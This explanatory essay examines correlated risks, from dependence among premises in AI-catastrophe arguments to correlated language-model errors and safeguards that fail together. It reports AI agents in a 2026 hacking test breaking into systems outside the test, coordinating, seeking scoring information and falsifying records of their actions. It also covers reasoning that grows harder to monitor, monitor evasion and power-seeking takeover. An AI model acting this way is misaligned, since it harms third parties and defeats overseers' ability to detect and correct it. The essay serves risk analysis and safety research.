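In the two-company example, calm years look exactly the same whether or not a crisis would tighten the link between the companies. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a tighter link should therefore still think so after 30 calm years. In a crisis, the chance that both companies fail is 20% if the link tightens and 9% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one crisis in which both fail should raise the probability of a tighter link from 10% to about 20%, and a second should raise it to about 35%.

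Treating an upper limit as an estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose none of 50 patients has died from a new operation, while 20 of 1,000 have died from the established one. A surgeon who compares the new operation's 6% limit with the old one's 2% death rate will reject the new operation, even though its record so far is no worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If none of ten possible complications has occurred in 100 operations, each has a limit of 3%, and adding them suggests that up to 30% of patients could have some complication. But none of the 100 patients had any complication, so applying the rule directly to complications of any kind gives a limit of 3%.

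Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also argue that cautious upper limits may backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend using all available information to form an honest estimate, even when the event has never happened. For DNB, holding enough capital for the least favourable case would take another 28 billion kroner, which is hard to justify without some reason to expect its risks to combine that way.

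A claim that joint failure is probable, not just possible, needs a precedent or a mechanism. The two pumps on one power supply have a mechanism, because a power failure would stop both. If the pumps came from different makers and ran on separate supplies in different countries, an engineer could reasonably start by multiplying their failure probabilities, then add some allowance for a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

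## Can the steps in an argument for AI catastrophe be treated as nearly independent?

Some people estimate the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by splitting a catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the results. As with the pumps in the previous section, this gives too low an answer if one hidden condition makes several steps likely at once and the probabilities ignore it. They usually reply that they judged each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, which would make the multiplication correct. The dispute is mostly about how well anyone can make such conditional judgments.

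### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known argument of this kind appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model what power over people would let them do. Here, such a system is misaligned if problems with its goals lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

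The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
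| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about how the premises are related. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. The product was about 1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high values.

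Carlsmith also warned that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He made some allowance for correlation. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out incentives, he gave the alignment premise 35% instead of 40%, because he expects misaligned systems to look less attractive when there is little reason to build them. With an 80% chance of strong incentives, these figures imply that he would give the premise about 15% if incentives were weak, since 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%. It is uncertain whether he allowed for enough correlation.

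### How sensible figures can give a product that is far too low

The chain rule, the rule for joint probabilities in the first section, works for any number of steps, however strongly they depend on each other. It is therefore valid to break an argument into steps and multiply their probabilities, provided each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have come true. The error comes from estimating a later step's probability under ordinary conditions instead.

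Suppose an argument has four premises, and the world is either benign (80% probability) or hard (20%). Each premise has a 10% chance of being true in the benign world and an 80% chance in the hard one. Within each world, the premises are independent. The overall probability of each premise is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%.

| Premise | Overall probability | Probability given the earlier ones | Probability of the hard world once this one holds too |
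|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 24% | 67% |
| Second | 24% | 57% | 94% |
| Third | 24% | 76% | 99% |
| Fourth | 24% | 79% | 99.9% |

Multiplying the premises' overall probabilities gives 0.33%, while multiplying their conditional probabilities gives the true figure of 8.2%, about 25 times as high. The figures differ because each premise that turns out true is evidence about which world we are in, as with the two companies in the first section.

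Someone who understands the problem can still adjust too little. If she moves only halfway from 24% to the right figure at each of the last three steps, she will get 2.5%, less than a third of the true probability.

The example shows what is possible, but not how large the effect is in any real argument. If each premise had a 20% chance in the benign world and a 40% chance in the hard one, its overall probability would still be 24%, but the true joint probability would be only 0.64%, about twice the simple product. So the size of the error depends on how different the two worlds are, which can't be inferred from the premises' overall probabilities.

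### What could make several premises true at once?

Very fast growth in AI capabilities could make several premises more likely at once. It would make the first premise more likely to come true by 2070. As Carlsmith notes, it would also leave less time to learn from failures and correct them, and give whoever is ahead a larger advantage. These effects would raise the probability of premises 4 and 5. But advanced systems could arrive soon through steady progress, or late in a rapid burst, so the truth of the first premise is only weak evidence of a rapid burst. Carlsmith also thinks serious risks can arise without one.

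Competition between companies or countries could affect even more of the premises. It strengthens the incentives to build powerful systems and gives developers a reason to use systems they don't fully trust. If safe systems cost more or do less, it also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. However, Carlsmith already gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, so learning that it is true can multiply the probability of any other premise by at most 1.25. In general, learning that an event with probability p has occurred can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/p.

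For premise 3, at 40%, the same rule allows a factor of up to 2.5, so assuming it is true could change our view of the later premises the most. Such a change is plausible because developers who can't control a system's goals probably don't understand the system well, so they may be unable to tell whether its goals are dangerous. Carlsmith gives the example of penalising a system for lying, which may train it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. The same difficulty would then make alignment, tests and monitoring all fail, and more capable systems would be better at predicting what people can detect.

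Part of this link is already in the premise, which includes the claim that the misaligned systems look attractive to use. The link also depends on why alignment is hard. If misaligned systems mostly fail in obvious ways, developers will catch them. Systematic deception requires a system whose goals extend far enough into the future for it to gain from waiting, and Carlsmith regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour that may not be common.

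Uncertainty about which view of AI is right can also make the steps correlated. A single view may predict how difficult alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds, though Carlsmith, in his replies to a critic, Nate Soares, says that the difficulty seems largely unrelated to the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. If several of his more surprising predictions came true, we should take the rest more seriously. In the same way, a lender's uncertainty about hidden risk made defaults correlated from her point of view.

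Carlsmith's replies also suggest a remedy. If an underlying factor drives several premises, the argument should include it as a premise of its own. In the four-premise example, the analyst would first ask whether the world is hard, then multiply the premises' probabilities separately for each case. This works if the analyst can name the factor and estimate its probability, which is much harder for AI than for the example.

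### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that list many stages, give each a moderate probability and end with a very small one. His reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* uses as its main example the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Even if Trump passed the first four, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each of the last two. That implies at most a 25% chance of the nomination for a candidate who had got that far, which is hard to believe.

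Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial probability might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but he places the mistake in the later stages. The entry explains that even someone who knows the probabilities must be conditional may not adjust them enough when the earlier successes are only hypothetical. He adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the overall probability.

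Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applies this criticism to the six premises. He argues that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares also thinks that if the first few steps come true, there is probably some force that makes the others likely.

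Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he tried to keep the versions consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% in the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. For the six premises he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the gap between the two results as a sign that he too had adjusted the probabilities of the later steps too little.

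Most of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith must come from something other than dependence, since Soares gives the third premise alone a probability of 90% and Carlsmith gives it 40%. Carlsmith says they differ because he gives more weight to hopeful possibilities about, for example, how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently society responds. This doesn't completely answer the criticism, because those possibilities may be true or false together.

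Dependence can also change Soares's estimate less than Carlsmith's. If we treat Soares's six figures as overall probabilities and know nothing about how the premises are related, the bounds in the previous section put the joint probability between 65% and 85%. Carlsmith's figures, treated the same way, give a range from zero to 40%. People with moderate views on each premise therefore have the most reason to think carefully about dependence.

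Small changes in the same direction compound quickly. One reviewer of the report kept Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise but gave 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95% for the others. None of these is more than double Carlsmith's figure for the same premise, but the product of all six is 30%, about six times his result.

### Is it enough to say that the figures are conditional?

If the probability given for each later premise already assumes that the earlier ones are true, it accounts for the dependence between them. Someone who gives 24%, 57%, 76% and 79% in the four-premise example will get the right answer by multiplying them, and raising that answer to allow for correlation would count the dependence twice. A critic therefore has to show that particular figures are too low, and can't just point out that the argument has many steps.

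Jeff Kaufman made this defence when Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the probability that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In a reply attached to Yudkowsky's original post on the fallacy, Kaufman said that his probabilities were all conditional already, but that he had not made this clear enough.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same defence of a five-stage estimate of AI risk. He gives these probabilities of escaping at each stage:

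- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- 70% that ordinary training methods prevent catastrophic misalignment
- 70% that more sophisticated methods do so if ordinary ones fail
- 60% that people see near-misses and shut the systems down
- 20% that the systems can't defeat humanity anyway.

The chance of failing at every stage is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that it isn't enough to say the figures are conditional. He objects in particular to taking a general "outside view" at every step, because the later steps describe very specific worlds.

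If ordinary training fails at the second stage, alignment has turned out to be harder than expected, which is a reason to expect the other methods at the third stage to fail too. If those methods then failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, and people missed or ignored the near-misses 60% of the time instead of 40%, the total would be 7.8%, three times as high. But Bentham's Bulldog may already have allowed for this, since giving the better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training makes sense if they are good enough to make up for the harder problem.

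A useful check is to ask for a premise's probability both with and without assuming the earlier premises. Someone who gives the same figure twice is treating the premise as independent of the earlier ones, whether or not she means to. Carlsmith's figures for the alignment premise, 35% and 40%, pass this check, although the difference between them could still be too small.

Breaking an outcome into steps can also make it look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% seems reasonable for any one year. This implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues more generally that listing many ways for something to happen can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many requirements can shrink it.

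Positive dependence makes this second error worse. If any one of the four premises in the example were enough for a catastrophe, adding their probabilities would give 96%, and treating them as independent would give 67%. The true figure would be 47%, because the premises tend to be true or false together.

The effect of dependence therefore varies with how many of the steps have to come true. Soares offers an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. If the three conditions tend to occur together, that figure is too low. Carlsmith raises a different objection, that humanity might survive without all three.

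### Do people's answers show that the premises are related?

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for the six premises. Their answers are positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. For example, reviewers who think alignment will be hard also tend to think that AI will go on to take power from humanity. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

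The analyst who calculated these correlations put almost no trust in the result. There were few reviewers, and the 15 correlations aren't independent, because a single very pessimistic reviewer can make many of them positive. They also measure relationships between opinions rather than events, so a gloomy temperament could make a person's answers correlate even if the premises were unrelated. And because the reviewers gave conditional probabilities, a reviewer who estimated them perfectly would get the right product however strongly her answers correlated with other people's.

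The correlations matter more when someone combines the answers of many people. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* does this, so one person's figure for the first step may be paired with another's for the second. Its best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. The essay argues that averages are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

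This shuffling can have a very large effect. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 20% probability and another gives each step 90%. Their totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. If we instead choose one of their two answers at random for each step, the average total is only 2.8%. Shuffling assumes that the second person is just as likely to be right about one step after being wrong about another.

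With the real survey answers, the effect was smaller. Keeping each person's six answers together raised the geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to very high values) from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary average from 9.6% to about 17.3%. Missing answers account for some of the difference.

In the discussion that followed, the essay's author accepted that correlation was its biggest limitation but defended independence as a reasonable approximation. The author argued that nobody had made a strong theoretical case for a large correlation between particular steps, and that an error of about 50% matters little when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. That is fair if the aim is to describe how widely opinions vary. It is less convincing for the average, which nearly doubles with correlation and is usually what a government would want when weighing the cost of a precaution.

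Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If people answer from different pictures of how AI works, and one of those pictures is roughly right, shuffling the answers discards information about how the steps depend on each other. If some people are just more optimistic or pessimistic than others, shuffling removes a bias. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

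### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side by asking how humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

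A catastrophe happens only if all four layers fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese and point out that safety depends on whether the holes in one slice are independent of those in the others. They estimate each layer's chance of failing given that the previous layers have failed, which is the correct method. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability that all four layers fail is 6.25%.

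They also argue that each layer faces a separate kind of challenge. Rivalry makes a ban difficult, for example, while conflicts over resources make alignment difficult. But layers with different weaknesses can still fail together, since the rivalry that prevents a ban may also lead companies to cut their safety work short.

*What are the odds?* (2025), a reply to the paper, identifies a more direct link between the last two layers. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. The reply assumes that such oversight succeeds exactly when alignment succeeds. If people have no other form of oversight, the fourth layer adds no protection once the third has failed, and the risk doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%. If methods that don't use AI would still work 20% of the time, the risk is 10%.

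This all-or-nothing assumption is probably too strong. Carlsmith expects that people may have help from narrow systems, or from systems that behave well in some settings even if others do not. A system used for oversight then needn't fail just because the one it oversees is misaligned. But if developers trained both with the same methods, a flaw in those methods could easily affect both.

Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects instead that the four layers may leave out some ways of surviving. For example, many misaligned systems might keep one another from taking over. Dung therefore treats estimates based on survival stories as an upper bound on the risk, and estimates based on chains of premises, such as Carlsmith's, as a lower bound. He recommends using both, because a lower bound above the upper bound would reveal a mistake.

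The suggestion is useful, but both methods multiply conditional probabilities, so both underestimate the risk if people adjust the later figures too little. In that case, Dung's upper bound may not be an upper bound. Agreement between the two methods would also be less reassuring than it seems, since they could share the same error.

### When a warning makes the next step less likely

Dependence may also be negative, with some steps making later ones less likely. A misaligned system that steals money or breaks out of a test might alarm people enough to stop the development of more dangerous ones. Carlsmith expects a good number of such "warning shots", and they are one of his main reasons for giving premise 4 a probability of only 65%. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power.

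Soares thinks society would waste such a warning. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he says did $10 trillion of damage without leading to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies that this example is fairly compelling, but that an AI system that killed 50 million people would probably provoke an extreme reaction. Soares largely agrees, but he doubts this case will arise because he thinks few systems could do so much damage without being able to kill everyone.

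A warning, such as an early failure, is evidence that the world is dangerous, but it also gives people a reason to make it safer. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Early failures occur with a probability of 80% if it is hard and 20% if it is easy. If nobody responds, a catastrophe follows 40% of the time if alignment is hard and never if it is easy.

| Reduction in risk after a warning | Catastrophe after a warning | Catastrophe without a warning |
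|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 75% | 8% | 8% |
| 90% | 3% | 8% |

In this example, catastrophe is less likely after an early failure than without one only if the response removes more than three quarters of the danger. A weaker response still saves lives, but early failures and catastrophe remain positively related. An argument that catastrophe is less likely after an early failure therefore has to show that people would react strongly enough to more than offset the extra danger the failure indicates.

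It may not be that effective. Carlsmith gives several reasons for doubt:

- Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the goal behind it.
- More capable systems may give fewer warnings because they avoid getting caught.
- Some developers may carry on even when everyone knows about the danger.

If AI improves slowly, people have years to respond to each failure, so the dependence between early failures and catastrophe may be negative. If it improves very fast, the same failures may come too late to help. The sign of the dependence can therefore change with conditions, as it did for stocks and bonds, and multiplying the overall probabilities could overstate or understate the risk.

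### No earlier crises to learn from

Market data can help us identify what kinds of dependence to look for in an argument about AI, but we can't use them to estimate how strongly its premises are related. Researchers had nearly 500 company defaults to study and still disagree about why they cluster, while nobody has observed a case in which all six of Carlsmith's premises came true.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, questions whether any of the estimates cited in policy debates are justified. It argues that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Uncertainty about how the steps depend on each other supports this criticism, since equally reasonable assumptions can change an estimate several-fold. But a government that uses no estimate still has to decide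 how much to spend on precautions, and Carlsmith notes that such choices often amount to bets about the future, even if nobody writes down a number.

The premises may also come true one at a time, which allows a limited test. If a forecaster gives premise 3 a 40% chance conditional on premises 1 and 2, that figure already takes those two into account, so their coming true shouldn't by itself change it. If she then wants to raise it to 70%, and has learned nothing else important, her original figure wasn't properly conditional and her product was too low.

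## Do failures of AI systems become more alike as the systems grow more capable?

Two large studies in 2025 found that more capable language models (AI systems that produce text) make more similar mistakes. This matters because developers often use one model to check another's work, and the check fails when both make the same mistake. The findings lend some support to the worry that Cappelen and colleagues' layers of protection could fail together. But wrong answers to test questions are very different from failed safeguards, and nobody has observed several layers of AI safety fail in a catastrophe.

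### The same wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
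|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The figure is 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. They found the same trend when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

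Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models with a different measure:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has ten options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time, so they would agree 64.4% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.30. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

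The two studies are not independent confirmations, because both used answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard.

As models improve, their mistakes can become more alike even while they share fewer of them. Suppose two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 25%. If they give the same wrong answer in 52% of the cases where both are wrong, which is the Helm figure, they share a wrong answer on 13% of all questions. Two stronger models each get 15% wrong, and both are wrong on 10%. With the figure of 74%, they share a wrong answer on only 7% of all questions. But if one model checks the other by comparing answers, the weak checker approves about a third of the other's errors and the strong one about half. Checking therefore removes a smaller share of the stronger pair's errors, although that pair is still more reliable overall.

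### Similar models or tempting answers?

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If about 75% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same one of three wrong options, two models that err independently will agree 60% of the time, the same as the average on Helm. More accurate models may also get fewer easy questions wrong, so a larger share of their errors would come from questions with a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the trend. But a question can be hard without having one especially tempting wrong answer.

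In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the wrong answers of 38 models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so for each pair of models they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. On average across ten sets of questions, pairs gave matching wrong answers more often than this estimate predicted. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, measured by how much better two texts compress together than separately. Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy, so their main result doesn't show whether shared failure rises with capability.

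This baseline still assumes that each model is equally likely to fail on every question. If some questions are hard for every model, two models will both be wrong more often than you would expect from their overall error rates, even if they err independently on each question. Hard questions have the same effect here as crisis years had for the two companies in the first section.

Shared errors make one model less useful for checking another, whatever causes them, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A checker from a different company may help if the errors come from similar training, but it will help much less if the questions are hard for every model.

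The format of a test can also create misleading patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on a single small model. Very little remained after a correction for guessing. Ali was looking for shared gaps in knowledge and did not measure how often pairs of models agree, so the result doesn't contradict the 2025 studies. It is still a reason to check their findings outside multiple-choice tests.

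In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. But some of the correlation may come from chance in the outcomes. When two forecasters both correctly give an event a 30% chance, both forecasts will be too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't.

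*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. In most of the tests, combining the models' answers hardly reduced the bias, whereas unrelated biases would have shrunk by a factor of roughly three to four.

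*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. It scored models on 62 tasks by a measure of deviation, where lower is better. The weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12. One pair of models is weak evidence against the trend. In the forecasting study, the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. Similarity therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and perhaps on the versions of the models.

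### Hundreds of copies join an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

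The share of agents that joined depends on which agents we count. The 700 that joined were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and about 58% of those that exchanged messages. But many of the agents that exchanged messages were not running at the time of the attack. Of the 533 that were already active on the message board, over 90% joined.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model have the same inclinations because training gave them the same internal settings. They differ only because text generation is partly random and because they encounter different things. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* illustrates this with estimates. Repeated runs of one model varied almost independently, but around the same error, so averaging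 more runs reduces the variation but not the error.

Suppose we are 90% sure that a new model would join an attack only 1% of the time in some situation, but think there is a 10% chance that it would join 90% of the time. The probability that any one copy joins is 9.9%. If ten copies were independent, the chance that all ten join would be about one in 11 billion. The actual chance is 3.5%, because all ten copies share the same inclination. Testing many copies in one situation can reveal that inclination, but it provides little evidence about other situations or other models.

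The agents also influenced one another. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours after one agent made a discovery and others shared it. METR had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In 97 cases, the reasoning mentioned obtaining information about how the test was scored, and in 25 it mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. These classifications, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that the attack involved both a shared cause, as in frailty, and contagion between agents. As with corporate defaults, the total number of failures can't show how much each contributed.

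OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against harmful hacking in order to run the test, so the same test that gave agents a reason to attack also removed a layer of protection. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained falsified records of what an agent had done. METR found only small trials of this, but they show how two safeguards can fail for the same reason, because an agent trying to cheat also has a reason to corrupt the records that would expose it.

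This single incident shows that hundreds of agents can misbehave together, but not how often they do or whether more capable agents are more likely to. METR's remit didn't include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### When one safeguard weakens and others improve

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so people or other AI systems can check it for signs of misbehaviour. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was OpenAI's most capable widely released model. Its technical report called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

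This safeguard therefore weakened as capability rose. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and harder to trick into breaking its rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them.

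These changes could offset each other. If a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, 0.2% of tasks involve undetected misbehaviour. Halving the rate of misbehaviour and doubling the share that monitors miss leaves that figure at 0.2%. Separate results for each safeguard can't show whether undetected misbehaviour rose or fell for Astra, because the rare tasks on which it misbehaves may also be the ones on which its reasoning reveals least.

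A comparison of two models also can't show that greater capability caused the decline, since the models may have differed in design too. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a new design called a looped transformer. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about its effect on Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. If those companies did, a single design choice could weaken the same safeguard across the industry.

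### How to measure whether safeguards fail together

The trend in the 2025 studies comes from comparing weaker models with stronger ones on the same questions. This differs from a change of regime, in which the same safeguards become more dependent on each other as conditions get harder. Goel and colleagues came closer to testing for this by comparing easier and harder questions. They found little change, but they too studied models' answers rather than safeguards.

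A better test would run several safeguards on the same attempts at misbehaviour, sorted by difficulty. For example, one safeguard could monitor an agent's reasoning and another its actions, and the attempts could range from clumsy to highly skilled. Every safeguard would have to check every attempt, even those another had caught. In ordinary use, a later safeguard may check only the attempts an earlier one missed, so its failure rate across all attempts remains unknown.

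The table shows two results that such a test might give if each safeguard misses the same share of attempts.

| Difficulty | Each safeguard misses | Both miss, if independent at each level | Both miss, if the link tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Medium | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| High | 30% | 9% | 20% |

Researchers would have to compare the safeguards within each level of difficulty. If they pooled the levels, the safeguards would look dependent even if their dependence never increased with difficulty, because both do worse on difficult attempts.

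Unlike economists, who have to wait for crises, AI developers can create difficult conditions on purpose. At the highest level of difficulty, 200 attempts would produce about 18 joint failures if the safeguards were independent and 40 if their failures had become more correlated, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure. At the lowest level, developers would need about 7,500 attempts to expect even three joint failures. The attempts would need to cover many tasks and several models, because 200 copies of one model working on one task could provide little more information than a single attempt.

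Even a good test would leave some doubt about real emergencies. A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and the hardest attempts researchers can devise may be easier to catch than those of a future system. But if the rate of joint failures increasingly exceeded the product of the separate failure rates as difficulty rose, developers would have direct evidence that their safeguards protect less in combination than their separate results suggest.
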